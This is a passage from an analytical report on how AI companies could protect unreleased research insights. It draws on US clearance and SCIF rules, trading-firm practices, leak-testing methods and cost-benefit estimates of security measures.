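| What happens to rule-breakers | Anything from a reprimand to loss of clearance or prison | A warning, dismissal or a lawsuit | Dismissals at OpenAI, a lawsuit by xAI |

AI companies seem to have published least about where staff may discuss sensitive work and which contacts they must report, although these rules matter most for protecting a secret that can be told in one sentence. Companies rarely publish their staff handbooks, so they may have such rules internally.

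The US government also advises businesses that don't handle classified information. According to *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added new case studies to its guide on insider threats in September 2026. The rules for classified work are a more useful comparison because they are stricter and more specific.

### Three conditions for seeing a secret

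The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the rules for contractors. A person may see classified information only if the government has found them eligible (usually called having a clearance), they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. A senior engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to read about a project she isn't working on.

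The rules define access as the ability and opportunity to learn something, whether or not the person ever learns it. By that definition, every OpenAI engineer who could open the shared code repository had access to the research in it. A company that counts only the people who have opened a file will underestimate how many people could leak it.

The rules also cover workers who don't need a secret for their job but whom the contractor can't reasonably keep from seeing or hearing it. This could include a cleaner in a room with an uncovered whiteboard. The government can vet the cleaner, but for an AI company, wiping the whiteboard is usually easier than vetting.

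An official decides what is secret and writes a classification guide for each subject, listing which facts to classify, at what level and for how long. Even for Confidential, the lowest level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If an AI company required its staff to do the same before restricting a document, it would probably restrict fewer documents.

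Contractors must also control their rough notes. The federal regulation *Safeguarding classified information* (eCFR) requires staff to date working papers, mark every page with its classification and destroy them when they are no longer needed. Staff must mark any papers they keep longer than 180 days as if they were finished documents. This would suit a research team, because a new training method usually exists in rough notes and chat messages long before anyone writes a report. Contractors also number each item of Top Secret material and take an inventory of it every year.

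### Deciding whom to trust

The US government decides who is eligible for a security clearance by applying the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, known as SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issues them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy. The 13 guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and outside jobs.

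Officials have to judge the whole person. They consider how serious and recent a problem is, how old the person was at the time, why it happened and whether it is likely to recur. Someone who fell into debt after a divorce and is repaying it may pass. But if officials still have any doubt, they must decide against the applicant.

The security clearance guideline on protected information covers the careless talk that worries AI companies, such as disclosure to friends, business contacts or people at a seminar or conference, even if the disclosure was only negligent. It also covers private companies' proprietary information, so an AI researcher who tells a rival about a training method could find it harder to get a clearance later. The guideline also lists copying material in a way designed to remove its markings, which resembles what Linwei Ding did with his note-taking app.

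The guideline also lets officials consider in an employee's favour that she had poor training or unclear instructions, or that she made an honest mistake and reported it promptly. An AI company could adopt that part almost word for word. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to consider whether its instructions were clear before it fired Aschenbrenner and the three safety researchers.

The US Security Executive Agent forbids discrimination by national origin in security clearance decisions, and dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American. A foreign relative is a concern if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Officials also consider which country the relative lives in and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are.

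The US security clearance process tests loyalty to one country, and an AI company with hundreds of foreign researchers can't use that test. The government does make exceptions for foreigners. Its contractor rules allow limited access authorisations for some employees who aren't citizens. A cover memo for the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) refers to a chapter about space inside American secure facilities for staff from close foreign partners. These staff resemble the embedded evaluators at AI companies, who also work inside one organisation while answering to another.

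Some of the other criteria would work badly in San Francisco. The government can't give a clearance to anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and it can't waive this rule. Unexplained wealth is a warning sign, but many AI researchers have become rich by selling company shares. A company would learn more by asking about payments from outsiders than by looking for expensive cars.

Government vetting also has problems. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to act on personnel vetting. An AI company that hopes to hand its vetting over to the government should not assume the government does it well.

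### Reporting trips and friendships

Cleared staff have to keep the government informed about their private lives. The Security Executive Agent lists what they must report in a directive called SEAD 3, which took effect in June 2017. Staff with higher levels of access must report more.

| Level of access | What staff report about themselves |
|---|---|
| Everyone with a clearance | Private foreign travel, contact with suspected foreign intelligence, close or continuing relationships with foreign citizens |
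| Secret and Confidential | Also foreign passports, attempted elicitation or blackmail, reporters who ask for protected information, arrests, serious debt, treatment for alcohol or drug use |
| Top Secret | Also marriage, live-in partners, foreign flatmates after 30 days, foreign property and bank accounts, unusual gains of $10,000 or more |

Employees normally have to submit an itinerary and wait for approval before a private trip abroad. The agency can refuse if the risk is unacceptable, and it can revoke the clearance of someone who goes anyway. Staff have five business days after returning to report any change of route.

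According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, contractors have more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites, and the Defense Department acknowledged early on that reporting each trip individually would be difficult. If each employee took one private foreign trip a year and each review took ten minutes, the work would require about 93 full-time reviewers. For an AI company with 2,000 staff, the same calculation gives 333 hours, less than a fifth of one person's working year. That workload is easily manageable, but staff may object to asking permission for a holiday. Advance notice, with the offer of a clean laptop, would provide much of the benefit without giving the company a veto over trips.

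The rule on foreign friends would be much harder to copy. Suppose 600 of the company's 2,000 staff are foreign citizens and each of the other 1,400 has three close friends among them:

- Reports about colleagues alone: 1,400 × 3 = 4,200

All of these reports would concern people the company has already hired, and foreign staff would take them to mean that their friendships were suspect. The company could instead ask about relationships that create a conflict of interest, such as living with someone who works for a competitor, and about any contact who offers money or keeps bringing up unpublished work.

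SEAD 3 exempts limited or casual public contact with foreigners from reporting, so staff need not report every stranger they meet at a party. Its rule on elicitation concerns attempts to get classified or otherwise legally protected information, and Rob, the collector at the birthday party, never openly asked Hannah for a secret. The contractor rules are a better model because eCFR's *Reporting requirements* covers efforts by anyone, regardless of nationality, to elicit information from a cleared employee. Rob's four remarks would fit that description if Hannah recognised what he was doing.

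People don't always report when they are required to, as MITRE's experiment with LinkedIn approaches suggests. The Security Executive Agent requires training when someone starts and once a year after that, which may be too little if people forget warnings within weeks. Posters can provide some reminders between sessions. The *SEAD 3 Toolkit*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes one about foreign agents who approach employees in person and another about those who pose as colleagues.

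The directive also specifies that a report on attempted elicitation should include the date, the people involved, how they made contact and what kind of information they wanted. The list has no separate item for what the employee told them, so an AI company should add one.

### Reporting colleagues

Cleared staff must also report colleagues who show warning signs such as heavy drinking, large debts, unexplained wealth, illegal drug use or an unwillingness to follow rules. They must report an apparent mental health problem if they have reason to believe it could affect the person's ability to protect secrets.

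Most people with these problems aren't spies. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 staff, including the company's two leakers, show at least one of these signs in a year. If colleagues reported all 200, only 1% of the reports would concern a leaker, compared with about 8% of the flags from the monitoring software described earlier. Reporting could also discourage people from asking for help with drinking or money. To limit this discouragement, SEAD 4 forbids officials to hold mental health counselling against anyone, but an anxious employee may not trust the rule.

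An AI company should leave out most of this list. It could ask staff to report conduct that directly involves secrets, such as photographing a screen, lending a badge or repeatedly asking for material from another team. It should also adopt the contractor rule that forbids reports based on rumour or innuendo. An "unwillingness to follow rules" is too vague to report, because it could describe a safety researcher who objects to a launch.

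Storing these reports is also dangerous. Situational Awareness lists the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government among the feats of intelligence agencies. An extortionist can use a file on someone's debts, affairs and foreign relatives to decide whom to approach and what to threaten. An AI company that collected the same information to prevent blackmail would have to protect it at least as well as its training recipes, so the company is better off collecting little and deleting it early.

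### Public places and secure rooms

The federal rule on conversation, eCFR's *Responsibilities of holders*, makes everyone with classified information responsible for keeping it out of public places, public transport, unsecured phone calls and any other communication that unauthorised people could intercept. The contractor rules repeat the ban and require companies to make sure cleared staff know about it. The rule suggested earlier for AI companies is slightly looser, because it would let two colleagues talk in an empty park.

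Intelligence agencies apply stricter rules to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the material they restrict most tightly by subject. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), also called ICD 705, allows staff to store, process, use or discuss SCI only in a SCIF, a facility that an official has accredited before its first use for SCI. RAND's highest level of protection for AI insights adopts the same standards.

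The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes some of the building requirements. A SCIF should have few or no windows. Any window must block sound, views and electronic signals from equipment, and on the ground floor it must also stay shut and have an alarm. Air ducts need bars or grilles. Pipes and cables that serve the rest of the building can't pass through the room, which makes it expensive to convert an ordinary office.

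The head of an agency may waive a requirement if there is a documented need, and the agency must report every waiver within 30 days. The head may delegate this power to one senior official, who can't be the person who accredits the rooms. An AI company could copy this separation at no cost by having someone other than the research manager decide whether a glass-walled room is secure enough for a secret meeting.

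ICD 705 also let agencies keep using older rooms until they were due for reaccreditation. In January 2025, more than 14 years later, the Director of National Intelligence issued a memorandum setting a deadline for all SCIFs in the United States to meet the standard, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). This suggests that some still didn't. An AI company that plans to move all its researchers into SCIFs should expect the work to take years.

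How many rooms a company needs depends on how many people know its secrets. Suppose each person with access to a compartment spends two hours a day discussing it, in groups of four, and a room is free for eight hours:

- 30 people: 30 × 2 ÷ 4 = 15 room-hours, or two rooms
- 1,000 people: 1,000 × 2 ÷ 4 = 500 room-hours, or 63 rooms

A company with a short list of people who know the secret could use two windowless meeting rooms that passed its listening test, and upgrade them later. In practice it would need a few more rooms, because people want to meet at the same times. If a thousand people knew the secret, the company would have to rebuild its office or let people ignore the rule.

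eCFR also requires contractors that store classified material to check at the end of each working day that everything is locked away. Entrance signs warn that guards may inspect people's belongings, and contractors can choose whom to inspect at random. The check at closing time is easy to copy: whoever leaves a research area last looks for papers, unlocked screens and full whiteboards. Searching bags is more intrusive and would not find a remembered idea, so it makes sense only where staff handle restricted documents or devices.

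### The OPSEC cycle

Classification protects facts that somebody has already identified as secret. An official would be unlikely to classify any of the four things Hannah told Rob. Government and military organisations use operations security to find such clues. The usual cycle has five steps, which Hannah's team could have gone through before the party:

1. Identify the critical information. The team wants to hide that its model learns from each customer, and that a launch is planned before December.
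2. Analyse the threat. A competitor knows of 24 possible research directions and can send someone to talk to the staff.
3. Look for vulnerabilities. The team asks what an outsider could notice and finds the storage shortage, the two new colleagues, the weekly contract meetings and the cancelled holidays.
4. Assess the risk. Storage and hiring each rule out many directions, and anyone might mention them while complaining about work.
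5. Apply countermeasures. Staff agree on a bland answer about resources, and the recruiters rewrite a job advert that describes the project too precisely.

The team repeats the cycle when something changes. After the launch, for example, it no longer has to hide that the model learns from customers, but it may still need to hide how the model does so.

The third step is the hardest, because team members already know what the clues mean. A colleague from another project could try to guess what the team is building from its adverts, conference abstracts and social media posts. If she guesses correctly in an hour, a competitor probably can too. She should already be allowed to know the answer, since the exercise might otherwise reveal the secret to someone new.

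A team can't hide every clue, and trying to would make its members sound strange. It can ignore clues that competitors already have or that would be very hard to hide. The exercise takes an afternoon and needs no government powers, so it is probably the easiest of these practices for an AI company to adopt.

### After someone breaks a rule

When a contractor learns that classified information may have leaked, it must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms an actual or suspected loss, the contractor reports it to the government agency that supervises its security. The final report names whoever was mainly responsible, explains how the contractor reached its conclusion and describes what it has done to prevent another leak. Google's investigator might have searched Ding's earlier uploads before closing the case if required to explain the decision to an outside reader.

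eCFR also requires a graduated scale of discipline. Contractors consider whether the employee deliberately ignored the rules, was negligent or has a pattern of careless mistakes. They keep records of small violations because five of them may be significant even if each one seems trivial. A scale for an AI company might look like this:

- An honest slip, reported promptly: a conversation and no penalty.
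- Repeated carelessness after a warning: retraining, and removal from the compartment for a few months.
- Deliberate disclosure to a competitor: dismissal and possibly a lawsuit.

Removing someone from a compartment lets a company act on a suspicion without firing them. In government clearance decisions, any doubt counts against the employee. That standard would be unfair for dismissals, because many people under suspicion are innocent. It is more acceptable for a temporary loss of access, provided the employee keeps their salary and can challenge the decision. SEAD 4 refers to review proceedings for people who lose their clearance.

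Governments also keep security records on people as they change jobs. Agencies enter clearance decisions in central databases, and a contractor has to report adverse information about a cleared employee even after that person has left. Court decisions protect contractors from defamation claims over reports that the rules require. AI companies have no such system and should not try to create one together. A shared list of distrusted researchers could keep an innocent person out of the industry, and companies could use it to punish whistleblowers or people who change jobs.

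The government can also threaten people with prison, which Situational Awareness lists among the things only the state can do. Companies benefit from this deterrent too, because stealing trade secrets is a crime, as Ding's conviction shows, but they can't bring criminal charges themselves.

### What clearances and secure rooms do not stop

Military staff have allegedly passed information to fake recruiters despite their security training. A clearance does not guarantee that someone will remain trustworthy either, because it is based on their past and present, and they may become angry, greedy or frightened later.

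The US government tries to catch changes in cleared staff through continuous evaluation, which runs automated record checks for as long as they hold a clearance. These checks may find an arrest or an unpaid loan, but probably not a grudge. Similarly, a SCIF protects against eavesdroppers outside but not against an insider who is allowed in the room. Security Executive Agent states that no amount of oversight "can replace the self-discipline and integrity" of the people who hold secrets.

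Clearances may still prevent leaks. Measuring their effect would require comparing leaks among similar people with and without clearances, and neither the rules nor the known cases provide that comparison. The public cases are also the failures, because there may be nothing to prosecute when vetting turns away a spy or a reporting rule makes one give up.

Fermi's silence about graphite is some evidence that less formal secrecy can work. But he had to keep quiet about only one result, when physicists could see who might use it against them. An AI researcher has to stay discreet about many results for years, and most of the people who ask are friends.

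Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can reach ISL3 while operating much like ordinary companies. Some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may need government help. They advise any company that might need those levels to plan early for the slow parts, including buildings, vetting and supplier checks. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness goes further and argues that only a government-backed effort could stop China from stealing AI if that became its top priority. He would put all research staff in SCIFs, require clearances and substantially reduce their freedom to leave.

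Restrictions on leaving the company would be the biggest change for staff. A company could put them in a contract, but a court might not enforce them, and many researchers would refuse to sign. Even if the government took over vetting and could threaten leakers with prison, the company would still have to persuade its researchers to stay.

### Trading firms

Quantitative trading firms have no security clearances and can't imprison anyone, yet Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that could be explained in an hour. If he is right, AI companies could protect short ideas from commercial rivals without the state's powers.

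His evidence comes from conversations with several people in the business. They may have been describing firms that were still successful, and a firm that had lost its best strategy to a competitor would be less likely to come up. They also described what a leak could do, which doesn't show how rare leaks are.

Secrecy might still be easier in trading. A strategy often makes less money once a competitor copies it, so a trader who talks too much may reduce her own bonus. An AI researcher who gives away a training trick doesn't make her company's model any worse, and she may gain a reputation among her friends for being clever. Companies could try to change this by tying more pay to long-term success, but one person's remark would rarely noticeably affect the value of her shares.

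The same difference affects how quickly a firm notices a leak. Suppose a strategy earns $1 million on an average day, and a competitor's copy cuts this to $500,000. After 20 trading days the firm has earned $10 million less than expected, and someone will probably investigate. The loss doesn't prove there was a leak, because the market might have changed instead. An AI company whose training method has leaked, by contrast, may see nothing unusual until a rival releases a better model months later, and even then the rival could have discovered the method independently.

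Trading firms can also keep their products out of sight. They don't have to publish papers to recruit people, and they don't sell their strategies to millions of customers who can experiment with them. AI companies do both to some extent, so their staff must decide more often what they can say. This makes written lists of public facts more important for AI companies.

Trading firms and AI companies both lose employees who remember their secrets. Where non-compete clauses are enforceable, a trading firm can keep a departing trader out of the industry until her knowledge is less valuable. California generally doesn't enforce these clauses, so an AI company there can only offer paid leave, which employees can decline.

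Aschenbrenner thinks the practices of secretive hedge funds would protect AI companies much better against ordinary economic espionage, though he doesn't claim that these funds could withstand a determined intelligence agency. Better protection against economic espionage is a reasonable goal for a company at ISL2 or ISL3, and most of what it requires, such as short access lists and discretion outside the office, doesn't depend on the government.

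## Testing the measures and weighing their cost

An AI company may never learn that a rival has its training method, so it has to test its precautions. It also has to ask whether they are worth the research time they take.

### Entry tests

In an authorised entry test, the company asks someone its staff don't know to try to get into the office without a badge. The tester might follow people in after lunch, or arrive with a toolbox and claim to work for the landlord. Two senior managers approve the plan in writing, and in a shared building the landlord also has to agree. The tester carries a letter naming the managers. A guard who catches the tester should call the managers on the numbers in the company's own directory, since a real intruder could print a letter too.

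The tester shouldn't force a lock, pose as a firefighter or open anyone's bag. If he reaches a research area, he puts a coloured sticker on the frame of a whiteboard instead of photographing what is on it. The company records how many doors he got through, how long he stayed before anyone spoke to him, and whether anyone reported him.

If staff stop a tester, the company has learned that one cover story failed at one door on one day. A run of failures is better evidence, but weaker than it looks. A tester who succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even after 30 failures in a row, a success rate of nearly 10% would remain plausible. The result is also misleading if reception knows which week the test will happen, or if the guards have seen the tester before.

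When a tester gets in, the company should report which door they used and when, but not who held it open. If the company names that person in an email to all staff, the next person who makes a mistake will hide it. The tester also shouldn't arrive on crutches, because that would teach staff never to help anyone.

Testers also shouldn't offer researchers fake bribes, because the company would probably lose more in trust than it gained in information. Situational Awareness lists regular integrity testing of employees among the measures needed to defend against states, but doesn't describe the tests.

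### Elicitation exercises

An elicitation exercise needs volunteers and an invented secret. Suppose Hannah agrees that a tester may try to get information from her at a company reception sometime in the next two months. The company gives her a card with a few facts about an imaginary project's storage, staff and launch date, so that the tester doesn't learn any real secrets.

After the reception, the tester writes down what he learned, and a colleague who hasn't seen the card tries to guess the project from his notes. Hannah separately writes down what she thinks she revealed. The difference between his notes and hers is the most useful result, because it shows how much she gave away without noticing.

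A good result shows that people who expected a test could protect facts they had no particular wish to share. They may do worse with a real discovery that took them two years and that they would love to explain. A volunteer may also have kept quiet about the imaginary launch date because she forgot it. A few ordinary guests should also write down what volunteers told them. If the guests learn as much as the tester did, the company has a general problem with loose talk, and training staff to resist skilled collectors won't solve it.

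The volunteers need to know the rules beforehand. The tester doesn't flirt, follow them to private parties or ask about their health, family or immigration status. Managers never see individual results. Someone tells Hannah the same evening who the tester was, so she isn't left wondering which new acquaintance was acting. Secretly testing all staff would make them suspicious of every stranger, which the prepared answers were meant to prevent.

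### Desk checks

Checking desks and whiteboards is cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest tracking the results of random checks over time to find recurring problems and improve training. A checker could inspect 20 desks and five whiteboards, chosen at random, after work on a different evening each month.

A clean result from 20 desks isn't conclusive, because if a tenth of all desks had something sensitive in view, the check would still find nothing about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The result is also weak evidence of what visitors could have read at noon. Counting items can mislead too, because one training recipe on a whiteboard matters more than 20 staff directories.

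The person checking desks must be on the access list for the team's work, or the check becomes another leak. She can leave a card on an untidy desk and record only the area and the type of problem. If the same desk fails three times, she can speak to its owner in private. The owner may have nowhere to lock up papers, in which case the company can provide a cabinet.

### Canary traps

A canary trap, which traces a leak by giving each reader a differently worded copy, needs only a few differences between versions. Two possible wordings in each of five places give 2⁵ = 32 versions, enough for a compartment of 30 people. A leaked passage that contains only two of the five places narrows the search to about eight readers.

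Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include canary traps among their ISL4 measures and suggest slightly altering training recipes or parameter settings. This could be expensive if an engineer copies a false setting into a real training run. Harmless changes, such as the order of two examples, avoid that problem but are lost when someone retells the idea in their own words, so the method works best against people who pass on copies. The ISL4 measures also include marking files uniquely for each user or team, which doesn't require false information.

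A canary trap shows which copy of a document leaked, but not who leaked it. Someone may have stolen the recipient's laptop or picked up her printout, so a match should lead to a search of the records, not to her dismissal. If no version appears outside the office, that proves very little, since a competitor can use the document without publishing it.

The method also makes it easy to find out who spoke to a reporter or regulator. A company should never use it on safety reports or anything staff send through the internal reporting channel, and should state this in its policy.

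### Why "no known leaks" is weak evidence

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company had a leak last year, and it would notice one leak in ten. It has noticed nothing. The probability that it had a leak is now:

- Leak, but unnoticed: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- No leak: 0.5
- Probability of a leak: 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.5) = 47%

A year without a known leak reduces the estimated chance of a leak by only three percentage points. If the company would notice nine leaks in ten, the same year would reduce it to 9%. The absence of known leaks is therefore only as reassuring as the company's ability to find them, and Google failed to notice Ding's uploads for more than a year.

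The company can estimate how well it detects leaks by staging some. For example, a trusted employee could upload ten harmless files that carry a restricted label, or ten volunteers could approach colleagues with odd questions. If security staff hear about only two of the ten, a year without reported leaks is weak evidence that none occurred. The estimate applies only to the kind of leak the company staged, so a test with uploads doesn't show how well the company would detect leaks through conversation.

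An increase in reports after training could also be good news, since staff may have begun to report approaches they used to ignore. A manager who is judged on having few reports has a reason to discourage them.

### What the measures cost

If 300 people each spend five minutes a day on security routines such as wiping boards, putting phones in lockers and swiping through extra doors, the company loses 25 hours of work a day, about what three full-time employees would do. Five minutes is roughly 1% of an eight-hour day. A 10% slowdown would mean 48 minutes per person.

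Other losses are harder to measure. When Dr. Chen waits a day for her summary, the company may lose nothing if she has other work, or a whole day if her experiment depends on it. She may also never ask if asking is too much trouble, and then nobody will know what the company missed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints from ISL3 upwards, and ISL5 may require staff to live on or beside the site. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively. None of these sources measured the slowdown, so the 10% figure is an assumption for exploring the question, not a finding.

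### What happened when the walls came down

One measured drawback is the effect of office layout on conversation. *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) describes the headquarters of two large multinationals that replaced cubicles with open-plan floors, hoping that staff would talk more.

Participants wore badges with an infrared sensor that detected whom they were facing and microphones that registered whether they were speaking, but not what they said. A conversation counted when two people faced each other within ten metres and took turns speaking. Bernstein and Turban compared these conversations with email from the companies' servers and, at one company, with instant messages.

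| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52, about 40% of those who moved | 100, about 45% of the floor |
| Period measured | 15 working days before and 15 after | Eight weeks before and eight after |
| Face-to-face time | Down 72%, from 5.8 to 1.7 hours a day | Down 67% to 71% |
| Email between participants | 56% more sent | 22% to 50% more |
| Instant messages | 67% more | Not measured |

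Executives at the first company also told the researchers that productivity had fallen by the company's internal measures. At the second company, 643 pairs of colleagues spent less time talking and 141 pairs spent more. Staff apparently found other ways to get privacy when everyone could see them, such as checking that a colleague was at her desk and then emailing her.

The size of the drop is uncertain, especially at the first company, where the standard error is large enough that the true reduction could be little more than a tenth. Neither study had a comparison group that stayed in cubicles, so another change during those months might explain part of the result.

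These findings weaken the objection that partitions must harm collaboration, but they don't prove that putting up walls would help. Both companies took walls down, and people who have got used to messaging may not start talking in person again when the walls return. The participants worked in areas such as sales, finance and technology, and may behave differently from AI researchers. The badges also couldn't distinguish useful discussion from gossip. Unlike a cubicle wall, a locked door between compartments stops some colleagues from meeting at all.

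Moving conversations into email and chat prevents passers-by from overhearing them, but creates copies that someone can steal months later. A company that needs partitions to block sight lines can reasonably install them on one floor first, ask staff after three months how they are getting on, and then decide about the other floors.

### Weighing a slowdown against a leak

Suppose a set of measures slows a company's research by 10% for a year but cuts the chance of a leak from 50% to 20%. The leak would erase the company's six-month lead over its rivals.

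- Cost: 10% × 12 months = 1.2 months
- Saving: (50% − 20%) × 6 months = 1.8 months

The measures have a net benefit of only 0.6 months on average, and changing any one of the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumption | In the example | The measures lose if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 10% | More than 15% |
| Reduction in the chance of a leak | 30 percentage points | Less than 20 points |
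| Lead that a leak would cost | 6 months | Less than 4 months |

The last assumption depends on how soon rivals would find the idea on their own. If they would find it six months after the company, and the leak happens halfway through that period, the company loses only three months of its lead. The measures then save 0.9 months, which is less than their cost. But if the company makes two such discoveries in the year, one after the other, and the original assumptions hold for both, the same measures save 3.6 months.

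Looking at the whole package can also hide a bad purchase. Suppose the cheap half of the measures slows research by 1% and cuts the chance of a leak from 50% to 35%, while the expensive half costs another 9% and cuts it from 35% to 20%:

- Cheap half: saves 0.9 months, costs 0.12
- Expensive half: saves 0.9 months, costs 1.08

The package as a whole passes the test, but the company should buy only the cheaper half. These figures are invented, but they show why each measure needs its own estimate. It also makes sense to apply the expensive measures only to insights with an unusually long lead.

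### How long an insight stays exclusive

No one seems to have directly measured how long AI companies keep their insights to themselves. The closest evidence is how long rivals take to match a model.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, its better performance came from a major algorithmic innovation and not from much more training compute. DeepSeek caught up "in a matter of months", as Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* puts it, releasing a comparable model, R1, about four months later in January 2025. OpenAI must have had the idea for longer than that, but rivals couldn't see that it worked until the announcement.

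Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* estimated that models whose weights anyone can download lag the most capable models by three months on average, although this figure changes as new models come out. *DeepSeek Don't Panic* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who judged that DeepSeek's earlier model V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older.

These figures fall on both sides of the four-month break-even point. The measures in the example would lose 0.3 months if the figure is three months and gain 1.8 months if it is ten.

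However, the time rivals take to match a model may differ from the time its underlying method stays secret. A rival may catch up by using a different technique, more chips or the model's answers as training data, without learning the original method. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others identify its key advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. It concludes, "Nothing stays secret forever". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that staff who change jobs speed this up.

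Some advantages may last longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effects of computing power, progress shared across the field and differences between developers. Some developers got far more out of the same computing power than others, which suggests that they had methods or data their rivals lacked. But the analysis gives each developer one average effect for the whole period, so it can't be used to tell whether any particular secret lasted three months or two years.

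Mertens and colleagues also found that computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The top model in the latest part of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as the top model at the start, while shared technical progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase. A leading company may therefore lose only part of its lead from a leak if the rival has far fewer chips. If only a third of the six-month lead came from the secret, the measures in the example would save 0.6 months and lose 1.2 months.

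The main results rest on one benchmark, and the data end before most reasoning models appeared, so secret methods may matter more now. They mattered more for small, cheap models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also says that companies could slow their followers considerably by keeping innovations secret, though followers would probably catch up eventually as long as the field shares some progress.

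### Who pays for secrecy and who benefits

Situational Awareness calls security a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would gain if all made an effort, but each is better off leaving it to the others. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security falls behind its American competitors. If the added security keeps its secrets from China, the whole United States shares the benefit.

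Using the earlier numbers, suppose four American companies know the same secret and each has a 50% chance of leaking it to a foreign rival, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is 94%. If one company cuts its own risk to 20%, that chance falls only to 90%, which saves 0.2 months of a six-month lead but slows the company by 1.2 months. If all four cut their risk to 20%, the chance falls to 59%, which saves 2.1 months, more than the slowdown takes away. Each company would therefore want an agreement or regulation that binds the others too, though a company has a stronger reason to act alone when only it has the insight.

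Aschenbrenner also compares progressing at 90% speed and keeping an edge with having no edge because everything leaks immediately. This makes the choice look easier than it is, because most measures stop only some leaks. He argues more persuasively that if companies may one day need strict security, they will lose less research time by introducing it gradually than all at once in an emergency.

The opposing argument is that ideas are more useful when they spread. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 17 innovations used in the initial training of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed five of them, and other researchers had developed the rest. This shows how much any laboratory depends on published work, though readers who worry about China may also see it as a warning. Safety methods spread the same way. If the inventors of reinforcement learning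 from human feedback had kept it secret, other companies might have released less controllable models.

In a similar dispute over computer security, companies objected that openness would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation, yet the trend towards transparency continued and doesn't appear to have crippled the industry, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). The comparison is limited because publishing a training recipe helps competitors build a rival product, whereas publishing the design of a lock helps outsiders find its faults.

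It is also unclear how much secrecy hampers outside safety researchers. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that inside information about training moderately changed some employees' views of the risk that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions. Others at leading companies said it made little difference.

The calculation in months counts a lost lead as a loss, even though a leaked idea still exists and one more company can use it. Someone who doesn't mind which company leads would count only the research slowed by security measures. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a year or two gives its holder time to make powerful AI safe would also count the lost lead as a loss to the public. Better data on leaks wouldn't settle whether a lost lead should count.

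*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that government restrictions on algorithmic breakthroughs probably wouldn't work for long and that their drawbacks would outweigh their benefits, except perhaps in a few very dangerous areas. A company could use a similar test to decide what to keep secret. It could publish safety methods unless someone gives a specific reason not to, keep commercial insights secret while they are valuable, and protect for much longer anything that would help people make weapons.

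### Why the experts disagreed

RAND's experts were similarly divided over soundproofing and shielded rooms. The doubters came from cybersecurity and the supporters from intelligence, and they may have been imagining different attackers. Cybersecurity engineers mostly see criminals who attack whatever is easiest to reach, while intelligence officers have seen how much effort a state will put into getting into one particular room.

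According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, people on both sides of the productivity argument generally accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense. In the example, this is a disagreement about the size of the lead and the chance of losing it, not about the 10%.

A small laboratory doesn't have to decide immediately who is right, because the disputed measures mostly belong to ISL4 and ISL5. If a meeting room fails the listening test, the laboratory can seal the door regardless of its views on foreign spies.

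### A programme for 300 people

The following programme starts with inexpensive measures that work against both careless talk and theft. It is meant for a laboratory that already has ordinary computer security.

| When | What to do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Put one person in charge. List the ten most valuable unreleased insights and who needs each. Remove access for people who have left or changed teams. Survey sight lines and turn exposed whiteboards. Tell staff where they may discuss unreleased work. Turn off automatic meeting notes. | Look again from the same places outside. Ask ten people to repeat the rule. |
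| First quarter | Restrict the ten insights to the people on their lists. Write pages of public facts and rehearse answers. Separate visitors from research areas. Cut off leavers' access everywhere at once. Protect internal reporting before monitoring anyone. | Run the first entry test and monthly desk checks. Stage ten harmless uploads. |
| First year | Create compartments for two or three projects. Review unusual file transfers fairly. Set up one device-free room. Fit blinds or partitions where cheaper fixes failed. Decide whether any insight needs ISL4. | Hold an elicitation exercise. Repeat the earlier tests and compare. Ask teams what slowed them down. |

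The first week needs little money. A half-hour meeting for everyone takes 150 working hours, and the survey and access review might take another 50. Together they take less than 2% of the week's working hours.

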